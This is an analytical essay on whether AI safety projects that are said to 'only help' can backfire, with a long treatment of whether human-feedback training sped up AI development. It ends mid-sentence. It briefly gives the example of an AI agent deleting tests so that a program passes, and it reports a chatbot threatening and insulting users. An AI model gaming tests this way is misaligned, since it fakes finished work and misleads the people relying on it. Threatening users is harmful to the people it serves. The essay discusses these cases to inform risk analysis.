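# Checking whether AI safety projects that "can only help" could do harm

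## What a sign-only argument claims

An AI safety project is an organised effort to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence does grave and lasting harm. Much of this work is technical research. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by several large AI companies. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a SecureBio study of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and a University of Toronto study of how sanctions work among groups of interacting language models. Courses and fellowships that train new researchers also count, as does political work. In 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, with the aim of persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced systems worldwide.

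The backers of these projects mostly hope to raise humanity's survival odds, meaning the probability that AI does not cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nobody knows what this probability is. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gathers several estimates of the probability that AI does cause a catastrophe on that scale. The philosopher Toby Ord had put it at about 10% this century. Experts in one survey averaged 18%, and the median expert in another gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* puts the risk at 2.76% for the next fifteen years, which is optimistic in a field where estimates of 10%, 20% or even 50% are not rare.

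Capabilities are what an AI system is able to do, and alignment is making the system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair a program until it passes its tests. An agent with weak capabilities fails, while a capable but poorly aligned agent may delete the tests, which takes some skill but doesn't fix the program. Much of the worry about advanced AI is about this combination of high capability and poor alignment on a far larger scale, so McAleese recommends alignment research but does not recommend faster progress in capabilities. The two can overlap, though, since he also expects more capable models to understand instructions better, which would improve both capabilities and alignment.

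Suppose a small nonprofit releases a free toolkit that any company can use to make its chatbots follow written rules more reliably. The nonprofit hasn't estimated how much the toolkit will reduce the danger from AI. It says it doesn't need to, because more reliable rule-following can only help.

### The argument, premise by premise

The nonprofit's defence is a sign-only argument: an argument for a project that relies on the direction of its effect and not on the size. ("Sign" is the mathematician's word for plus or minus.) Written out in full, it goes like this:

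1. The project has a route to lowering the risk.
2. The project has no route to raising the risk.
3. So survival odds cannot fall, and they may rise.
4. The stakes are so large that any rise is worth its cost.
5. So the project should go ahead.

"Lowering" and "raising" compare the world with the project to the world as it would have been without it.

Premise 1 is usually easy to support. If a company's rules forbid its chatbot from helping anyone make a pathogen, and the toolkit makes the chatbot break that rule less often, then one way for things to go badly has become rarer. That is enough to support the premise, even though the route can be long and the project can easily fail to produce that result.

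Premise 4 rests on multiplying the value of humanity's survival by the change in its probability. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* gives a simple version of this calculation. It values survival at $1 quadrillion at least, about ten times the yearly output of the world economy, so cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth at least $1 trillion. That valuation justifies enormous spending, though not quite for "any rise" in the odds of survival. At $1 quadrillion, a project that costs $1 million has to raise the odds by at least one in a billion to be worth its cost. The size of the effect also matters when two projects that both improve the odds compete for the same money.

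Critics sometimes compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, without evidence, something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer calls the comparison a straw man. He says no major AI safety advocate has argued that the probability of advanced AI is irrelevant because the impact would be so high. He adds that people sensibly wear seatbelts on short drives, where the chance of a serious crash is around one in a hundred million. Published risk estimates range from a few per cent upwards, so he seems right that the stakes premise does not depend on tiny probabilities.

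But by the same calculation, a project that raised the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would do $1 trillion of damage. High stakes are therefore no reason to go ahead with a project until someone has established whether it raises or lowers the risk, and the argument relies almost entirely on premise 2 to establish that.

Premise 2 is that the project has no backfire path, meaning a chain of causes by which a project meant to lower a risk raises it. Evidence for premise 1 does not support premise 2. *When is AI safety research harmful* grants that safety research very likely reduces the danger from powerful AI, given that somebody deploys it, but the same research may also make deployment more likely. For example, nobody could sell a household robot that killed babies while it cleaned. Basic safety work removes that obstacle, possibly without fixing deeper faults that appear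 only in stronger systems.

The overall risk is the chance that somebody deploys powerful AI multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. In an invented example, the research cuts the chance of catastrophe after deployment from 10% to 8% but raises the chance of deployment from 50% to 70%. The overall risk then rises from 5% to 5.6%. If the chance of deployment rose only to 60%, the overall risk would fall to 4.8%, and Premise 1 would still be true.

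Premise 2 gets surprisingly little defence, given how much of the argument depends on it. It is harder to support than premise 1, which needs only one chain of causes, because it is about every chain of causes that starts with the project, including those nobody has thought of. Since no one can check them all, people are tempted to assume that work aimed at safety must produce it. Debate also tends to focus on other claims. Those who think AI is harmless dispute the stakes, those who think the research is useless dispute premise 1, and defenders prepare for the objections they are used to hearing. The people who know a project best have little reason to look for damage. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* records the objection that safety researchers are biased towards speaking well of their field, their colleagues and potential employers.

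None of this makes premise 2 silly. The best argument for it is probably that changing the course of AI on purpose is hard, so a project that struggles to have its intended effect may well be too slight to have a large unintended one. But this is a reason to think that any backfire paths are weak, which is a claim about size rather than sign.

### Real instances

Few people write the argument out in full, and the nearest published versions come with hedges.

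McAleese comes closest to making a sign-only argument. He sorts possible actions by whether they are "robustly positive", meaning very likely to be beneficial across a wide range of scenarios. He counts safety research as robustly positive because it lowers existential risk and is "unlikely to backfire and increase existential risk". He gives no estimate of how unlikely, though he estimates much else in the paper. For example, he guesses that superintelligent AI would have carried an existential risk of about 50% if it had arrived in 2022, and that each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by roughly one percentage point.

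He does consider the risk of backfire in other areas. He declines to call slowing AI down robustly positive, because delay could let cheap and powerful hardware pile up for less careful developers to use, or leave humanity exposed for longer to other dangerous technologies. He warns that a single missed consideration can turn well-meant work into harm, and quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a soldier "fighting on the wrong side". But he does not run the same check on safety research. Saying "unlikely" is more honest, but premise 2 requires a stronger claim, because an unlikely harm can outweigh a likely benefit if the harm is big enough.

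Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, supplied a unit of measurement. In a post of 1 April 2022, which Speyer quotes at some length, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's chance of surviving was close to zero and suggested that people work instead to help it "die with slightly more dignity". (A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that only the title and the closing answer were April Fool's jokes.) His measure of dignity was the log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds in the gambler's sense are p/(1 − p), and the log odds in bits are

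log₂(p / (1 − p)).

One extra bit doubles the odds of survival. This raises a 50% chance of survival to about 67%, and a 0.1% chance to about 0.2%. The second gain is much smaller in probability but equal in log odds. Measuring in log odds can keep people working when the chances look hopeless. It cannot show whether a project raises or lowers the chance of survival, because log odds always move in the same direction as the probability.

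Yudkowsky did not mean that all safety work earns some dignity. He complained of people who defend a long shot by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and wrote that such schemes are "usually actively harmful", partly because they take resources from more realistic efforts. He also opposed lying to keep people's spirits up, because it would destroy the trust people need to coordinate. One commenter took his point to be that most people's judgements about small gains in the odds "systematically have the wrong sign".

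Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, responded to this gloom with a more hopeful view. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the groups working on the problem stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. He concluded that "every bit of improvement in the situation helps our odds". Taken literally, that is close to a truism, since an improvement helps by definition. It becomes a sign-only argument when someone assumes without checking that a particular project is an improvement, and Karnofsky's own examples (alignment research, standards and monitoring, security research) make that easy to do. But in the same piece he acknowledged that some actions worth taking risk making the situation worse, and he has said elsewhere that he has to live with the possibility that his own total impact will be negative.

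### Expected value, with the harms included

The usual way to defend a risky project is with an expected-value argument. One estimates the probability and size of each possible outcome, good or bad, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report from Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, gives some simple examples. A 99% chance of saving 10 people is worth 9.9 lives in expectation, and a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people is worth 12. A third option has a 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,800. Its expected gain is 36 lives and its expected loss is 18, for a net gain of 18, which is better than either of the others. If the chance of killing 1,800 people were 3%, the option would have a net expected loss of 18 lives.

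A sign-only argument is useless for this last option at either setting, because premise 2 is false of it. People who insist on premise 2 cannot defend a dangerous project that is still a good bet. A project with a backfire path does net harm only if all its backfire paths together outweigh all its helpful ones.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a software model in which work on existential risk may lower the risk or accidentally raise it. In some simulated futures, the work causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. For a large project on AI misalignment, the placeholder settings gave a 97.3% chance of no effect, and the remaining 2.7% was split 70 to 30 between good and bad effects. Users can change all of these numbers, but a user who believes that a project can only help has to explicitly set the chance of harm to zero.

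The group's report on risk aversion compares two hypothetical existential-risk projects that differ partly in how certain they are to help rather than harm. The riskier project had a larger expected effect but was less certain to help. It did roughly ten times better on plain expected value when the benefits were long-lasting. When the calculation gave strong extra weight to the worst estimates, the riskier project scored worse than doing nothing, while the safer project's score stayed the same. Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund in May 2026 that uses this general type of modelling to divide donors' money between causes, based partly on explicit assumptions about uncertainty and attitudes to risk.

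Many of the method's inputs are guesses, which is an obvious weakness. When the 2023 model assumed a long future, the average over 150,000 simulated runs still swung between positive and negative from one attempt to the next, and it stabilized only after billions of runs. Rethink Priorities also concedes that putting a probability distribution on something people are truly ignorant about can create false confidence. Much of the appeal of arguing from direction alone is that, if premise 2 were true of a project, nobody would need these guesses to know that it does no harm.

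## When the direction of an effect can be known without its size

Someone who finds a banknote on the pavement knows she is richer before she sees how much it is worth. Computer scientists and epidemiologists have worked out rules for inferring the direction of an effect without knowing its size, including an exact condition under which the inference is valid.

### Signed diagrams

A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. In a signed diagram, each arrow also has a plus or minus sign, depending on whether the cause makes the effect more or less likely. The computer scientist Michael Wellman turned such diagrams into a formal method in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990). He thought the usual numerical models were "inappropriately precise for many applications", according to *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative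 probabilistic networks* (Carter, 2022).

Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the definition for events that either happen or don't. There is a plus arrow from A to B if

Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | not A, x) for every x,

where x is any combination of other circumstances. In words, A never makes B less likely, whatever else is going on. A minus arrow reverses the inequality.

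Now suppose that A affects C only by way of B. The change that A makes to the probability of C is then a product of two differences:

Pr(C | A) − Pr(C | not A) = [Pr(B | A) − Pr(B | not A)] × [Pr(C | B) − Pr(C | not B)].

Each bracket has the sign of one arrow, so the sign of a path's effect is the product of its arrows' signs. To use invented numbers, suppose the nonprofit's toolkit raises the chance that chatbots reliably follow their rules from 60% to 80%, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% if they do and 10% if they don't. The chance of catastrophe then changes by 0.2 × (−0.05), falling one percentage point from 7% to 6%. Other numbers would change the size of the fall, but the chance would still fall as long as both arrows kept their signs.

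Effects that reach C by separate paths add up instead of multiplying. If two paths have the same sign, the total effect has that sign. If one is positive and the other negative, the direction of the total is unknown unless we know which path is stronger.

Wellman illustrates the method with a medical example. A treatment makes a cure more likely but may have side effects, so nobody can tell from the signs of these effects alone whether to treat. A test helps to detect the disease but carries some risk of complications. The choices about testing and treating combine into eight strategies, one of which is to test the patient and then withhold treatment whatever the result. Compared with doing nothing, this adds the danger of the test and leaves the disease as it was, so Wellman can reject it without knowing how common the disease is or how dangerous the test is. He rejects four more strategies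 with slightly longer arguments. The remaining three are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to treat only after a positive test. Choosing among these requires numbers, and he concedes that signs are "not sufficient to resolve true tradeoffs".

### The condition for a valid argument

In epidemiology, *Signed directed acyclic graphs for causal inference* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2010) connected signed arrows to the sign of an intervention's causal effect. A companion paper, *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009), contains the most useful result here. If every path that follows the arrows from a cause to an outcome is positive, then more of the cause never means less of the outcome on average, once the analyst has allowed for anything that influences both.

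So a sign-only argument is valid if and only if every path from the project to humanity's survival is positive. If one path is positive and another negative, either can outweigh the other, depending on the strengths of the arrows, without any sign changing. Premise 2 of the nonprofit's argument, that the project has no route to raising the risk, states this condition in everyday words.

This condition is strict because each arrow needs a sign that holds in all circumstances. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (2012) deals with influences that are positive in one situation and negative in another. The standard method marks these with a question mark, which then tends to spread through the rest of the diagram. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, states that a path has no sign if any of its arrows lacks one. The toolkit probably has an arrow without a fixed sign, because reliable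 rule-following lowers the risk when a careful company writes the rules and may raise it when a criminal gang does. The nonprofit could narrow its claim, since Wellman's notation allows a sign that holds only under a stated condition. If it gave the toolkit only to companies it had vetted, it could perhaps defend a plus sign for those companies.

In real applications, people usually get the signs by asking experts, as *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (2013) notes. That paper belongs to a line of research that tries to resolve conflicts between paths by sorting influences into strong and weak, so that a strong positive influence can outweigh a weak negative one. This is a sensible fix, but it reintroduces a rough estimate of size.

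Carter found a different fault in the method. Wellman and most of his successors assumed that an arrow could be reversed without changing its sign, so that if X makes high values of Y more likely, seeing a high Y makes high values of X more likely. This is true of yes-or-no variables but can be false of others. Carter's example is a probe that measures the temperature near a spacecraft's fuel tanks on a scale from 0 to 10. The probe is normally exact, but it occasionally breaks and gives a random reading between 5 and 10. A reading of 4.9 therefore guarantees a temperature of 4.9, while a reading of 6 leaves a small chance that the probe has broken and the temperature is below 4. Scores on a rule-following test could mislead in the same way if the highest scores sometimes came from models that had seen the answers. The objection doesn't affect reasoning forward from a project to its outcome,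 which is the only kind of reasoning a sign-only argument needs.

It does need a complete diagram, and whether unknown paths leave the direction undetermined is a separate dispute.

### The offset ratio

Adding two plausible paths makes the toolkit fail the condition. Engineers who spend less time fixing misbehaviour can spend more time on capabilities, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare. A company whose chatbot behaves well may also release a powerful system sooner. The table gives invented numbers for these paths, in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

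| Path from the toolkit to catastrophe | Sign | Modest effect on release | Large effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better behaviour | − | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Faster progress | + | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Earlier release | + | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Total change in risk | ? | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Offset ratio | | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The offset ratio is total expected harm divided by total expected benefit. If the toolkit has a modest effect on release dates, the harms come to 0.7 points and the benefit to 1.0, so the ratio is 0.7 and the toolkit lowers the risk overall. If the effect is large, the harms come to 1.2 points and the toolkit does net harm, even though each individual effect has the same sign in both columns.

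This sum is valid only if the effects are small enough to add without interacting and nobody has counted the same harm twice. Double counting is a real risk here, because a company that makes faster progress will tend to release earlier as well.

A ratio of 0.7 leaves little room for error. If the true harms were double the estimate, they would come to 1.4 points, which would reverse the verdict. Published estimates of the total risk from AI differ by much more than a factor of two, so an error that large in one path would not be surprising. At a ratio of 0.05, the true harms would have to be more than twenty times the estimate to change the verdict. A defender with a ratio that low has something almost as good as premise 2, and could reasonably go ahead on a very rough calculation.

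### A side effect that exists, and one that wins

Arguments about safety projects often conflate three claims: that a backfire path exists, that its effect is large, and that it outweighs the benefit. Suppose a start-up announces that the toolkit helped it launch its chatbot three months early. Then a backfire path exists, and premise 2 is false. But this is a poor reason to withdraw the toolkit, since three months at one small company may barely affect the risk.

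Whether a project does more good than harm depends on how large the harm is compared with the benefit. An effect on release dates that does 0.9 points of harm is large, but the toolkit would still be well worth having if its main benefit were 3 points instead of 1. In a weak project, even a tiny harm can outweigh the benefit. The size of a harm matters in its own right mainly because a large one may be worth fixing. The nonprofit might keep most of the benefit and reduce the harm by changing who gets the toolkit, or when.

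Energy economists have argued about these distinctions for far longer. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons claimed that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists now call the lost part of an expected saving the rebound. A driver who burns 1,000 litres of petrol a year and buys a car that needs 20% less fuel per mile would expect to save 200 litres. If she drives 5% more because driving is cheaper, she burns 840 litres and saves only 160, a rebound of 20%. She would have to drive over 25% more to burn more petrol than before.

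These economists use "backfire" to mean a rebound above 100%, which is an offset ratio above 1. A rebound of 20% already counts as a backfire path in the sense used here for AI projects, but it is far below the level that would cause net harm.

Rebound occurs almost everywhere, and backfire seems to be much rarer. Steve Sorrell's 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, *The Rebound Effect*, drew on more than 500 studies. It put direct rebound mostly below 30% for household heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries. For whole economies, the evidence was weaker and the estimates were higher. Some models predicted backfire, but Sorrell did not conclude that better efficiency routinely raises energy use. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2016) also found little support for backfire. But *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound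 effects* (Brockway and colleagues, 2021) concluded that rebound across the whole economy may cancel more than half of the expected savings.

Losing more than half of the saving is serious, and anyone who planned around the full saving would be badly wrong, but part of it remains. This evidence doesn't give a base rate for AI safety, where the side effects come through competition between companies rather than fuel bills. It does show that a side effect can be widespread and large while the original policy still does some good.

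### A programme that made things worse

Sometimes the harm outweighs the benefit, as it did with prison visits meant to deter young people from crime. In the 1970s, prisons in the United States began running programmes in which young offenders, or children thought likely to offend, met inmates who described prison life in brutal detail. These became known as "Scared Straight" programmes after *Scared Straight!*, a 1978 documentary about one at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey. The visits were cheap and would presumably frighten teenagers into staying out of trouble, and few people could see how they might cause crime.

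In *"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, Petrosino and colleagues (2013) included only trials that assigned young people to the programme or to no programme, either at random or by a near-random method such as alternation. They found nine, with 946 participants. Seven reported usable figures on new offences. When these seven were pooled, the odds of offending were about 1.7 times higher in the group that visited the prison, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.4. If 30% of the comparison group had offended again, about 42% of the visitors would have done so.

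The trials were small and old, and they could not establish why the visits did harm. Perhaps some teenagers admired the inmates, or felt they had to prove they weren't afraid. The reviewers could find the harm without diagramming the causal paths, because random assignment measures the combined effect of all of them, including those nobody has thought of. Every expected path pointed towards less crime, so a sign-only argument for these visits would have seemed quite convincing at the time.

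It is one case, and a famous one because the result was so embarrassing, so it can't show how often well-meant programmes do harm.

### Guessing the numbers for AI

People who want an offset ratio for an AI safety project have to estimate most of the numbers by judgement, because nobody can run an experiment in which some worlds get the project and others don't.

Rethink Priorities did this in its 2023 model. For its large AI misalignment project, with a budget of roughly $8 billion to $28 billion, the placeholder settings left a 1.89% chance of a good effect and a 0.81% chance of a bad one. They also made the harm, if it came, 30% as large as the benefit would have been. The offset ratio is therefore

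(0.81 × 0.3) / (1.89 × 1) ≈ 0.13.

With those chances, the project would do net harm only if a bad effect were more than about 2.3 times as large as a good one. A member of the team later said it also seemed plausible to him that the project was somewhat more likely to have an effect, but that the effect was less likely to be good. He thought a few billion dollars would probably change things one way or another.

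Even at such a low ratio, the possible harm affected the results. One user's run with the default settings gave an average benefit equivalent to 154 years of healthy life for every $1,000 spent. Under the weightings that penalised risk most heavily, the score fell to −56. More than 99.6% of the simulated futures showed no effect, so both scores depended on fewer than 0.4% of them.

Using the simple ratio also assumes that the futures a project saves are as valuable as those it destroys, which Rethink Priorities warns may be wrong. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would otherwise have spread quickly through space, the harm would be concentrated where there was most to lose. The expected value of the work could then be "massively negative" even though most of its effects were good. The model draws each input independently, so it cannot account for this correlation.

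Rethink Priorities' 2026 model covers a fund for AI safety work and can score it under eight attitudes to risk, some of which give extra weight to avoiding harm. According to the group's *Frequently asked questions*, the model does not yet include a project's indirect or downstream effects, though the group planned to add them later in the year. All of the toolkit's harm in the table above comes from two downstream effects, faster progress and earlier release.

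### Compared with what

The toolkit lowers the risk by 0.3 points compared with the nonprofit doing nothing. But the nonprofit's money and engineers could have gone to another project. If they would otherwise have produced a better way to detect dangerous behaviour, which lowered the risk by 0.5 points (also an invented number), then choosing the toolkit is a mistake, because it leaves the risk 0.2 points higher than it would have been.

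One can draw this as another, negative path, in which the toolkit takes resources from other work that would have raised survival odds. Almost any project that uses scarce money or talent has a path like this, so hardly any project can meet the validity condition if the baseline is the best alternative use of the resources.

A defender can fairly object that this baseline is too harsh. A donor who gives to the toolkit might otherwise have spent the money on a boat, and an engineer who is keen on chatbots might never have worked on detection. The project should be compared with what would really have happened, which is often less valuable than the best use anyone can imagine. Its harms should be judged the same way. If a rival group would have released a similar toolkit a month later, most of the faster progress, earlier release and better behaviour would have happened anyway. The project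 then adds less harm and less benefit, and the offset ratio may hardly change.

The 2023 model from Rethink Priorities used both baselines. For research into better global health or animal welfare programmes, it subtracted the good that the same money would have done if spent directly on those programmes. It compared projects on existential risk with a world without the project. Either baseline is legitimate, but the claim that a project "can only help" is much weaker under the second, because it leaves out the good the money could have done elsewhere.

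### Averaging log odds

Yudkowsky's measure, the log odds of survival, rises and falls with the probability of survival when that probability is known. But a project with an uncertain effect has to be judged by some kind of average, and the average log odds can move in the opposite direction from the average probability.

Suppose the chance of survival is 0.5%, and a risky project would change it to either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. The project raises the overall chance of survival to 0.55%, the average of the two. But it lowers the average log odds from about −7.64 bits to −8.30 bits, which is the average of −9.96 (at 0.1%) and −6.63 (at 1%). A sure chance of about 0.32% would have the same log odds.

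The reversal happens because a fall from 0.5% to 0.1% is a bigger change in log odds than a rise from 0.5% to 1%. The fall divides the odds by about five, while the rise only doubles them. In probability, the rise is the bigger change, at 0.5 percentage points compared with 0.4 for the fall.

Averaging log odds has another odd result. Someone who doesn't yet know how the gamble turned out has a 0.55% chance of survival, or log odds of −7.50 bits. Once she finds out, her log odds will be either −9.96 or −6.63 bits, which average less than −7.50. If she wanted to maximise her average log odds, she would prefer not to find out.

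The log measure still has some merit. A gambler who expects to place many more bets does well to stake only part of her money each time, because a ruinous loss would shut her out of the later bets. Maximising the average logarithm of her wealth leads her to bet this cautiously. People working on AI risk may be in a similar position while the chances of survival are poor and many small opportunities lie ahead. But for a single decision about whether a project makes survival more likely, the average probability of survival gives the right answer by definition.

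The choice of average also affects estimates of the danger itself. *Dissolving AI Risk* reported a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes human control. That figure is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the forecasts. The same analysis gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone add more than 2.6 percentage points to an ordinary average, so that average must be well above 1.6%.

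## Safety work that speeds up AI development

One of the harms in the invented table came from engineers who spent less time fixing misbehaviour and used the time they saved to improve capabilities. Real safety work can speed up AI development in this way and others. A technique that makes a model behave better may also make it easier to sell, and the revenue pays for a larger model. A researcher who joins an AI company because she worries about safety may turn out to be very good at building AI. A donor may give a company early funding, hoping to make it careful. In each case, capabilities advance sooner, so people have less time to solve the remaining alignment problems before dangerous systems arrive.

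McAleese guesses that each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. If that is right, bringing superintelligent AI forward by a week would raise the risk by about 0.02 points, and bringing it forward by a year would raise it by about one point.

### Whether faster progress is worse

Some people dispute the assumption that faster AI development is worse. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Someone could accept this argument about AI's benefits and still think that faster development leaves less time for alignment.

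Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different reason in February 2023. He thought the safest course was for very capable AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. Like McAleese, he worried that hardware would pile up during a delay and that companies would then use it to scale up abruptly. Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on human feedback, has a similar view. He would rather the first AI that transforms the economy cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump in spending afterwards. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can't study realistic examples of deception until then.

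Christiano concluded that these effects cancel most of the benefit of holding back useful techniques. If "most" means three quarters, the harm from a week's acceleration falls from 0.02 points to 0.005. The argument also depends on there being spare computing power. Once companies buy computing power as fast as suppliers can build it, little is left for a sudden jump.

### Training from human feedback

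The best-known alleged case of safety work speeding up AI is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher. This works well for video games, which come with a score. But nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for a task like scrambling an egg, and a program that learns from a crude rule will often earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

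Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written rule with human judgement. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The first program then trains to earn a high predicted reward, which produces new clips for the person to compare. The reward model gives each clip a number r, and the predicted chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

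e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the choices people made. The method needed about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for. People had to judge less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment.

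The 2017 team gave two reasons for the work. They were concerned that AI systems would pursue goals that differ from ours. They also said that many useful tasks have no clear scoring rule, and that getting round this would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". The second reason fairly describes what their critics later objected to.

Christiano himself mainly wanted to prepare for later alignment work. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. He expected this to fail for very advanced systems, whose actions people can't judge properly, and wanted to work on remedies such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But all these remedies require a system that can learn from expensive human evaluations, and before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to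 thought even basic training on human evaluations was impractical.

Researchers then applied the method to language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Someone who asked it a question might get a list of further questions, because web pages that contain one question often continue with more. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They also ranked several answers to the same request from best to worst, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. GPT-3 was then trained with reinforcement learning to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

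The result was InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When InstructGPT had to stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback had helped OpenAI's customers more than making a model 100 times larger, and that for now alignment was a better investment than size. They were pleased, with good reason, because companies are more likely to adopt an alignment method that earns back its cost, but such a method also makes AI a more profitable business.

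### ChatGPT and the charge of acceleration

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, having trained it with nearly the same method as InstructGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z in an interview that ChatGPT was fundamentally the same technology that programmers could already use through OpenAI's interface. She said that human feedback had perhaps made a small difference, but that the public's reaction was totally different.

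In January 2023, Christiano published a defence of his work on human feedback against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be small. He also argued that human feedback wasn't yet very important to company profits, and that somebody else would have developed it by the time it was. In the meantime, he said, it let researchers test their ideas about alignment on real systems and made the harder problems easier to study.

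Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, quickly replied that he was very confused to read this so soon after ChatGPT, since human feedback was roughly the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3. He had been warning for two years that the method would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He said its defenders had told him at the time that it would have little commercial effect, and also that it probably wouldn't happen without them.

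Christiano thought ChatGPT had instead succeeded because it was free, easy to use and conversational, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become since 2020. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have done about as well. There was some evidence for this. Late in 2022, OpenAI offered programmers one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and a newer one trained with reinforcement learning, and the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement. Habryka replied that imitation gives a company much less control over what a chatbot says, and that offensive remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

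Microsoft's new Bing chatbot seemed to offer a test case in February 2023, when it threatened and insulted several users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had skipped the reinforcement learning. Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot needed human feedback to be a sellable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that some older models without reinforcement learning did not. Neither of them knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is weak evidence for either view. Nearly all the leading developers later used human feedback or something close to it, which fits Habryka's view a little better, though Christiano could answer that it had become the easy choice.

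Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed human feedback anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something earlier or differently matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm the work did "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects". This answer is right, and it also rules out defending the work by arguing that its effects are good without estimating how large they are. Christiano had already written that research on human feedback is not automatically good.

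He conceded that debate and similar methods, which he had expected to start working with fairly small language models, needed models roughly 100 times larger. This weakens his case, because researchers could have left human feedback to others and spent those years on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. If the next step had to wait for larger models anyway, starting early helped less than he had hoped.

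Christiano made what he called a wild guess about his own effect on the pace of AI development. He put himself among the 100 people who had accelerated it most, but not in the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

### From dollars to weeks

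Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first called this estimate totally unreasonable, because investment also depended on better chips, GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google and many other factors. He thought that if each of these got credit on the same scale, the total would far exceed the amount by which investment actually varies.

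He later found a flaw in his own objection. The squares of independent influences add up, not the influences themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent factors could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that he was counting all AI spending in 2023, including work inside companies like Google. He guessed that the total was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that 2% to 5% more total investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful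 as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general-purpose AI. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

Christiano didn't show how he got from per cent to weeks, but a simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose that progress depends only on investment, and that investment grows at a steady yearly rate g. Raising it permanently by a fraction s moves everything forward by

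ln(1 + s) / ln(1 + g) years.

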